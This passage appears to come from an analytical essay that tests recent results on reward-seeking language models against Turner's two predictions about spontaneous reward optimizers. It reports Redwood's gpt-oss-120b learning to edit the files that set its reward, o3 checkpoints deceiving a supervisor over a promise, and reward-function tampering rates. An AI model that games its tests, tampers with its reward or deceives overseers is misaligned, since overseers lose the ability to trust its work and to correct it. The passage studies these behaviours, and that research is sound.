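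Intervening on a model's internals can give stronger evidence than reading its words. Anthropic found that suppressing the representation of graders in Claude Fable 5 changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The changes were mostly in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no sharp rise in misaligned behaviour. This shows that the representation affected what the model did, but again it doesn't show why the model took graders into account.

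### Turner's two predictions

The first of the predictions that Turner published in December 2025 is that nobody will show that training has spontaneously produced a reward optimizer. It fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication describes a system that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse kinds of task.
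2. The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task doesn't count.

Here is how the recent results compare with these conditions:

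| | Reward over task, more than 70%, diverse tasks | From standard training | Tries to influence the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late o3 checkpoint, promise-keeping | Possibly over 70%, but on one task | Arguably | No |
| Late o3 checkpoint, odd and even numbers | Sometimes, but on one task | Yes | No |
| Redwood's gpt-oss-120b | Not shown outside coding | Arguably | Arguably |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama model | No, it still answers the user | No | No |

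The 87% figure doesn't meet the first condition, because a model that breaks its promise both finishes the task and pleases the grader. The other copy comes closer. It believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and it kept its promise 91% of the time, which should have left the task undone. But it may have kept its promise partly because it had just read thousands of documents about honesty. Even the early checkpoint kept its promise 76% of the time in the same experimental condition.

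It is also debatable whether this behaviour came from standard training. The documents contained no instructions to maximize reward and no examples of it, but they changed the model's beliefs, and Turner's criteria don't cover that case. The behaviour fails the third condition regardless, because the model deceived a supervisor within the task and did not tamper with the grader.

Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b comes closest to a counterexample to Turner. It learned through reinforcement learning to edit the files that determined its reward, which is a borderline case between reward tampering and gaming the tests. To count against Turner, it would have to make the same choice on many kinds of task when it could have done the task properly. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tested tampering with the reward function directly, but found a rate of 8 in 33,000, far below 70%.

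None of these results therefore refutes the first prediction. The second can fail only if the first does. It concerns whether a reward optimizer would arise from reinforcement learning itself or because the model had read that AI systems want reward. It fails if a reward optimizer also appears in a model that has read nothing about AI, if it persists after a reliable method of removing stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or if a credible analysis traces it to reinforcement learning alone. The o3 checkpoints, gpt-oss-120b and Llama had all learned about AI from their pretraining text, so even a clear case of tampering by one of them wouldn't settle this second question.
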